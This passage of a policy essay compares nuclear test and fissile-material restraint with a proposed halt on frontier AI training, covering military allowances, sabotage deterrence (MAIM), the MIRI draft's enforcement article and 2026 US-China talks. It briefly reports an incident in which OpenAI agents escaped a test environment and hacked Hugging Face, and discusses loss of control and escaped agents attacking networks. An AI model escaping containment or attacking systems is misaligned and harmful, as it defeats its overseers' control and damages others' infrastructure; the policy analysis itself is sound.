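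Engineers also extended the life of the W76, the most numerous American warhead, without testing it, but they had to work hard to restore the process for making Fogbank, one of the warhead's materials. Treaty opponents had other evidence that skills were fading. In 2008 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, spoke of a "serious brain drain" of veteran weapons designers and technicians, and the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory said that budget cuts were weakening its simulation codes.

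Modernisation has continued since. GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, planned to invest more than $60 billion in its modernisation programmes. Williams (2026), the agency's head, testified that it had produced the first B61-13 bomb, meant for hardened and large-area targets, almost a year early. The NNSA's request for 2027, which also covers naval reactors and non-proliferation work, is $32.8 billion, up 29% in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

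The test moratorium has limited what American weapons designers can confidently change, and other countries' restraint has limited their designers too. The moratorium has not frozen the American arsenal or made it cheap to maintain. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and gain a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, and a freeze on testing preserves the value of its data.

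### The moratorium under strain

The CTBT has 188 signatures but is not in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have nevertheless declared testing moratoria, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested since.

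In October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In 2026 his administration accused China of a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia and China both deny testing. The seismic evidence on Lop Nur is inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, explains that nobody can demand a short-notice inspection of the site until the test ban treaty is in force.

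Current and former American officials disagree about whether to resume nuclear testing. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told The Washington Times (2026) in March that not testing put the country at an "intolerable disadvantage", though he said no decision had been made. In May Chris Wright, the energy secretary, saw no need for explosive tests, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026). The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, thinks very low-yield tests would provide some extra information but are not needed for stockpile stewardship.

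By the autumn both governments were still refraining from nuclear tests. Russia's foreign ministry said in September that the country continued to observe its moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT. At the end of that month the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that Washington was also pressing Beijing for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

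An unratified ban has therefore held for three decades among the largest nuclear powers, mainly because their weapons establishments could manage without tests. The dispute over Lop Nur shows that a suspected test can weaken the ban even if it is too small to confirm. A rumour of a forbidden run in a closed military data centre could weaken a training halt in the same way.

### A ban on new fissile material

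Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty banning their production for weapons. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, worked out a negotiating mandate, which the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva adopted in March 1995. The treaty was to be "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable".

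The mandate left open whether the treaty would cover material that states already had. India and the recognised nuclear powers wanted it to cover only future production, while Pakistan, Egypt and others wanted it to cover existing stocks as well. Shannon's compromise let delegations raise the issue during the talks, so the Conference could approve the talks without settling it. The Conference has 65 members and works by consensus. A committee met briefly in 1998, and in 2009 the members agreed on a work programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked the programme. A draft that the United States proposed in 2006 left out both existing stocks and international inspections.

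The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world has about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and about 140 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Its recent figures for five of the countries concerned are roughly as follows.

| Country | Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | 680 |
| United States | 38 | 480 |
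| China | 3 | 14 |
| India | 0.7 | 5, mainly for submarine reactors |
| Pakistan | 0.5 | 5 |

The uranium totals include material for naval reactors and other uses, but the two largest nuclear powers could still stop production for decades without running short. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. China is thought to have stopped around 1990, but has never formally said so.

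Pakistan argues that a cut-off would make its disadvantage against India permanent. The table only partly supports this argument, because Pakistan has nearly as much plutonium for weapons as India and far more uranium suitable for bombs. Its case depends on what India could add. India keeps several tonnes of plutonium separated from power reactors outside international inspection, and could in principle use it in weapons. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual rules, which allowed it to import uranium for its civilian reactors and save its own for bombs. Pakistan received no such exemption.

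China could make a similar objection to a training halt, since its best models are some months behind the American ones. Applied to AI, Pakistan's remedy of counting existing stocks would mean retiring the strongest existing models or barring armed forces from using them. Either measure would be harder to verify than a limit on plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal in a vault, because copies of a model are easy to hide.

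There are other ways to compensate the side that is behind. The leader could share a model, since copying one costs almost nothing, though it would probably refuse to share anything with military value. A halt could also allow the side that is behind to do more post-training, or limit how many chips the leader uses for military inference. The leader would have to accept a smaller advantage in each case.

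The consensus rule in Geneva has let Pakistan, which expected to lose from a cut-off, keep the other states from negotiating one there. MIRI's draft needs the agreement of only two governments at first, so a small state could not veto it, but either of the two could block it for the same reason.

### The right to leave

A state that fears falling behind may still sign a treaty if it can withdraw. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs called the test ban treaty's 90-day withdrawal clause "a satisfactory means of escape". They also worried that the Soviet Union might abruptly repudiate the treaty and then carry out a comprehensive series of atmospheric tests. Easy withdrawal reassures each side that it can leave if it needs to, but also makes it worry that the other side will leave.

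Finke surveyed the exit terms of earlier agreements and found that they mainly specify how a state may leave, not what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. Several arms control treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the need to defend against terrorists and hostile smaller states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, which some members still do not recognise.

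Clinton's sixth safeguard made this kind of clause more specific. Each year officials would certify whether the stockpile was safe and reliable, and a failure to certify would count as an extraordinary event. Under a training halt, defence officials could, for example, report each year whether their existing models could still protect military networks, and they would have to present agreed evidence before citing a failure as grounds for leaving. The evidence would have to be specific, because officials could truthfully say every year that their models were out of date.

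For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke notes that this notice period would be shorter than most of those in a sample of 86 international agreements, and that faster construction could make even four months too long.

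That reasoning fits an outsider starting from nothing better than it fits a departing member. An armed force with 100,000 chips in service could spend the four months' notice preparing data and code, start training the day it expired, and finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 12 days. If it obeyed the rules until the last day, its rivals would have four months' warning, which is much better than none. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give them more, but a defence ministry would find that exit far more damaging because it would lose its large clusters in the process of leaving.

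Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty allowed withdrawal, and Japan withdrew as soon as it could, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for omitting the clause. A minimum term would suit AI poorly if algorithms kept improving quickly, because a state might want to leave long before the term ended.

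### Stewardship for AI models

Neither MIRI nor Finke proposes an AI equivalent of Stockpile Stewardship, so its contents have to be inferred from the nuclear programme.

| Nuclear programme | Possible AI counterpart | Help it would give to breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment of warheads | Yearly tests of each military model for accuracy and security flaws | Little |
| Life extension | Small post-training runs, and moving models to new chips | Some, by keeping training staff in practice |
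| Subcritical experiments and simulation | Small training experiments below the compute limit | A great deal, if they produced better algorithms |
| Readiness to resume testing | A cluster, data and tested code kept ready for a frontier run | Almost everything a state would need |
| Detection research | Research on verification | None, and it would make cheating harder |

A model's parameters do not decay as a warhead's materials do, but the conditions in which it is used change. An opponent fields a new vehicle, a port is rebuilt, or attackers find an input that makes the model give wrong answers. Testing and small updates would deal with most of these changes, and could probably stay below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The technical case for a large stewardship programme is therefore weaker than it was for warheads, but the political case is stronger because a funded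 programme would give military laboratories a reason to support the halt and their scientists a reason to stay.

The nuclear parallel fails on readiness. The United States maintains the ability to resume testing 24 to 36 months after a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* judges that underground tests would probably be impossible within a few months. Other governments would therefore have time to see the preparations and respond. A military data centre, by contrast, could change its software in hours. A safeguard that kept a frontier run ready to start would remove the little warning the halt provided.

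Skills are harder to assess. Fine-tuning uses much of the same software as pre-training, so people who fine-tune models would keep most of their expertise. They would lose practice at keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months, which they can learn only from large runs. Barry Hannah, a Navy warhead expert, suggested an annual rehearsal for nuclear testing, in which crews would prepare a shaft and lower a mock device into it. The AI version would be a large training run on random data, which would give engineers practice but produce a useless model. Inspectors would have to be sure that the data were random, and rivals would reasonably ask why a state that meant to keep the halt needed the practice.

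Existing models would preserve some of the knowledge needed to train frontier models, even if the engineers retired. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were rapidly getting better at AI research, so a state that kept its 2026 models would also keep capable assistants for rebuilding a training programme. Retired nuclear weapons designers left nothing comparable behind. Limits on staff or research budgets would therefore lengthen breakout time less than limits on chips and the links between them.

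A sensible programme would pay for testing, security and small updates, publish its total training budget, and exclude standby clusters and general research on algorithms. Military laboratories might consider this a poor offer compared with the lasers and supercomputers that nuclear scientists received. But if negotiators added more ambitious research to win them over, other governments would have good reason to suspect that the programme was preparing for the end of the halt.

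## The United States and China: threats of sabotage and the talks of 2026

A halt would work only if the United States and China both stopped frontier training and kept their military work within the permitted limits. Each would first consider what it would gain or lose on the day training stopped. Each would also need a way to respond if the other cheated, and the best-known proposal is to threaten sabotage.

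### The gap a freeze would preserve

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about three months to a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's October estimate for cyber tasks was six to seven months. *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a newspaper column by Mahmood (2026), cites unattributed estimates of six to twelve months. Benchmarks miss models that companies keep to themselves, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos, so the gap between the models the two armed forces could use may be different.

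The gap in chips is much larger. According to Mahmood, China makes only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, and most of what it uses comes from smuggled American chips or from remote access to chips abroad. Mahmood gives no source for these figures either, but even if they are wrong by a factor of three, the United States would still be far ahead.

During a freeze, both countries could still run as many copies of existing models as their chips allowed, so the difference in their chip supplies would matter more to their armed forces than the gap of a few months between their models.

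China would also have trouble declaring its chips. Under the MIRI draft it would have 120 days to register its large clusters, so it would have to admit to owning smuggled chips. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would appear on another country's register, and Chinese forces could lose access to them in a crisis.

An equal limit on computation would also favour the side with better algorithms. If the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated holds, a laboratory six months ahead gets as much from a training run as its rival gets from one 2.4 times as large. With a two-year lead, the rival's run would have to be 36 times as large. These are upper limits, because some of the American lead comes from chips and data, and Chinese developers could learn from published research.

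China would gain the most from being allowed to train narrow systems. Its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, and the software a drone uses to recognise objects needs very little computation. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in frontier models would turn into military domination, and lists manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and logistics among the strengths that claims of such domination neglect. American planners might therefore worry that a halt would not limit drones, while Chinese planners might worry about chips.

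### Whether Washington should widen its lead first

Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to extend their lead over China by up to two years before they negotiate. They believe that closing loopholes in export controls would persuade Beijing to accept a deal soon, because a later one would be worse for China. Mahmood argues that past arms control agreements either set equal limits or came after one side concluded that it could not win. The Washington Naval Treaty was of the second kind, and Japan's withdrawal from it suggests that the weaker side might eventually abandon such a deal.

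In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to threaten to throttle China's progress, but as a way to get a mutual deal.

The disagreement is about how Beijing would respond to a widening gap. It might settle, or it might decide that the Americans would never offer acceptable terms, and so put more money into its own chips. The record of export controls gives only modest support to the view that it would settle. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese models are still only months behind.

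Delay would also weaken the case for a military allowance, which depends on existing models being safe enough to leave in use. After two more years of frontier training, the models available by then would be much better at AI research and at breaking into networks. A government that wants both a halt and generous military terms therefore has a reason to negotiate early.

### Deterrence by sabotage

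*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how two rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They start from the fear that a state racing to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Losing control would put everyone at risk, and a state that kept control might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, for example by finding every hidden missile submarine or building a missile defence that no rival could penetrate.

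Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any such project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take years longer and cost much more.

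A state could escalate in five steps. The last column of the table is an inference about a site that also runs military software.

| Step | What the attacker does | Effect on military software at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Steals details of the project | None |
| Covert sabotage | Tampers with data or code so that the model trains badly | Little, if the tampering stays within the training run |
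| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling or a nearby power plant | It stops working |
| Physical attack | Strikes the data centre | It stops working, and people may die |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | Depends on the target |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep the threats stable, they want states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow more transparency about what happens inside them.

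*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because it regards AI as increasingly essential to military strength. It does not propose a training halt, and it argues that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race. Its strategy would still draw a line similar to that of a halt with a military exemption, since rivals would threaten to sabotage a bid for superintelligence but tolerate drones. No agreement would define the boundary between the two.

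### The main criticisms and the replies

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation were among the critics who questioned MAIM's analogy with nuclear deterrence soon after the strategy appeared. Mutual assured destruction relies on a state's promise to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM would require it to attack first, in peacetime, because its intelligence services thought a rival's software was becoming too capable.

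Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that states could reliably detect a dangerous project early or stop it. Sabotage might only delay the work, since a developer with a backup copy of the model could resume elsewhere. David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft, worried that if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a state that waited for proof might have too little time to act, so the threats would have to apply to an earlier stage.

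Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect surveillance or an exact red line, because a government unsure how its rival will react still has reason to hold back. They also thought that frontier projects would be hard to hide from determined spies, and that the alternatives to deterrence had worse problems.

The reply is persuasive about small risks that add up, since a leader who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of losing a $50 billion data centre will hesitate. It is less persuasive about accidents, because vague lines also make it easier to attack, by mistake, a project that was never a bid for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself lists defining escalation thresholds and watching rivals' projects among its "wicked problems", which have no clear solution.

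A halt would help with this problem because a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP gives both sides a common line, and inspections give them better evidence than espionage does. The threat of sabotage could also help enforce the halt. MIRI's proposed council could not punish either of its founding members over that member's objection, so the threat of sabotage might be the only penalty that the United States or China had reason to fear.

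If military use of existing models were allowed, the NSA could keep Mythos and China could keep its own cyber tools, so both would still have the means of sabotage. But as both sides used those tools to repair their networks, a state that wanted to stop a forbidden training run might have to resort to an openly destructive method sooner.

### When the suspected data centre also serves the army

Suppose American intelligence concluded that a large Chinese data centre was training a banned model, and the same building ran software the Chinese navy used to search satellite images. An attack on its power supply would stop both. Chinese commanders would know they had lost some of their surveillance, but not whether the Americans meant to stop a training run or to blind them before a war. The danger would be the same if China attacked an American site that supported Maven.

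Nuclear strategists have studied a similar danger. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2018 that states increasingly use the same satellites and radars for conventional and nuclear operations, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear attack. The loss of an AI data centre during a crisis could cause the same confusion, even if the data centre did not support nuclear forces.

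Building data centers in remote places would protect civilians, but rivals could still mistake what a site is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that transparency would stop rivals from attacking sites that only run consumer services. It would be harder to show that a military site was harmless, because the owner would have to reveal more.

Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones have badly damaged three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. The attacks show that such sites are vulnerable, but not how a nuclear power would respond to an attack in peacetime, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

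*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a more deliberate approach, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors call Plan A. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy computing capacity that the other had built since signing. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the data centres might be built in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where they could be destroyed without killing anyone or starting a world war. The verification equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

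Armed forces could hardly use such sites, because no military would run its targeting software on chips that its main enemy could switch off. The new capacity under Plan A would therefore have to be civilian. Armed forces would have to rely on chips that predated the deal, and rivals would want to know how many there were.

The most useful remedy would be to keep military software off any cluster large enough for a frontier run. Rivals could then agree not to attack declared military sites and threaten only the large civilian ones. But a protected site would be the best place to cheat, so its size would have to be limited. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would at first need 3.2 years for a 10^26 FLOP run, but after two years of algorithms improving sixfold a year, it could reach the same capability in about 32 days. The size limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and military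 services would lose chips each time it fell.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft would turn some sabotage into lawful enforcement. Article XII allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities, when there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acted would publish its aims and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would agree not to treat a measured action as aggression.

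This improves on MAIM because the victim would know in advance which activities could provoke an attack, and the attacker would have to explain itself publicly. Article XII also rules out using enforcement as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government.

The promise not to treat an attack as aggression would be hard to keep if the target also served armed forces. A general whose intelligence network had just failed would raise the alert without waiting for a published statement. The draft also lets states attack on their own evidence, as MAIM does. An agreement with a military allowance would need another rule, such as requiring a state to warn the other side's command directly before acting against a site that served its forces. The warning would lower the risk of war but make the action somewhat less effective, because the suspect would have time to copy its model.

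### September: a slower pace and no halt

The diplomacy of 2026, which began with companies, did not attempt anything like this. Over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other incidents and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic added to the alarm. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that development should slow.

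Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would first work inside each frontier company, with access like its employees'. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so armed forces would keep receiving new models under his plan, only more slowly.

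Amodei's plan treats military power mainly as a constraint on how far to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists three possible agreements with China that he described. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, a harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. None of them would restrict the use of AI for targeting or intelligence. Amodei argued that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compared it to missile treaties that left each side its deterrent. On CBS the next day, he suggested talks with China like those with the Soviet Union, according to *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (Fox News, 2026).

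The comparison to missile treaties is the closest the plan comes to a military allowance, because those treaties limited a weapon without disarming anyone. Companies had their own reasons to prefer a slower pace to a pause. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official, describes fatalism in the industry, where many assume that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. Martin adds that no company wants to slow down without assurance that the others will too.

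Amodei later ruled out a halt more firmly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He proposed American legislation that included speed limits, and supported talks with China alongside continued export controls.

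China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips to widen the American lead. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that China was unlikely to negotiate after the essay had labelled it a "grave danger" and "militarily existential".

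### The Washington summit and the Accord

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so it was the first only of this Trump administration.

Xi Jinping was in Washington that week and called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit produced no binding agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports instead that they agreed to create the channel.

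An incident channel could help armed forces even without a halt. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Either government could also use it to give warning before acting against a suspected data centre. Its usefulness would depend on whether the Chinese and American commands trusted the messages, and neither side has publicly tested it in a crisis.

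On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors.

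Mahmood objects that the Accord leaves out autonomous weapons and does not legally compel anyone to act. The Accord could still affect armed forces, because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw in one of those models would also have found it in a military system. The Accord has no rule for what the Pentagon should do in that case.

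### Shenzhen and Geneva

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. Washington had tightened restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting.

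The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

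Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, but he barred autonomy only for major actions, which leaves a large gap between the two standards. A drone that steers itself for the last kilometre after its operator chooses a target could meet both, while a swarm that chose its own targets during a small border clash might meet only the second. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower but clearer understanding, recorded in a White House statement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

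The two governments could not easily check each other's compliance with the Shenzhen understanding either. An inspector would have to watch officers at work to learn whether a human had made a decision. The understanding is therefore closer to a declaration of policy than to an arms control agreement, though it might still help if each side wrote it into its military orders.

On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

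The Accord and Amodei's proposals concern how companies develop models, while the Geneva talks and Bessent's account concern how armed forces use them. A halt with a military allowance would have to cover both, but neither set of talks addresses its hardest question, which is how much training a military may do. Diplomats who write rules for drones have no mandate to measure training compute, and auditors hired by AI companies have no right to enter military laboratories.

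If rules on military use are kept separate from rules on training, governments could agree on human control of weapons before they work out how to verify limits on training. But officials may settle the military rules first and then treat everything those rules do not forbid as permitted, including large training runs. Negotiators could prevent this with a short clause stating that rules on use do not authorise any particular kind of training.

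### What Chinese official texts ask for

Chinese government documents support both human control and military AI. A position paper that China submitted to the UN in December 2021 urged states, and major powers above all, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI and to keep weapons under human control. If the Chinese government took this position literally, it could accept a freeze that stopped the United States from pulling further ahead.

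China's defence planners also want more of the systems that a military allowance would permit. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that the Chinese armed forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and warned of a growing technological gap. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces and of the means to counter them. Narrow systems would meet much of this demand, but planners who fear a growing gap would also want to know whether a freeze would keep them from closing it.

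Party writing about frontier models has become more alarmed in tone. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that such models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Mahmood reports that China's intelligence chief has also described AI as a serious threat to the Party's rule. The risk of losing control of AI would be a reason for Beijing to limit its own laboratories as well as American ones.

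The Party journal essay, the 2019 white paper and the 2021 paper together suggest that, in return for accepting a ban on large training runs, China might want to keep building unmanned forces and to limit the American advantage in chips. The essay is not a negotiating position, however, and neither paper considers such a ban. Washington's current policy allows China to keep building unmanned forces, because nothing restricts Chinese drones, but Washington refuses to limit its advantage in chips.
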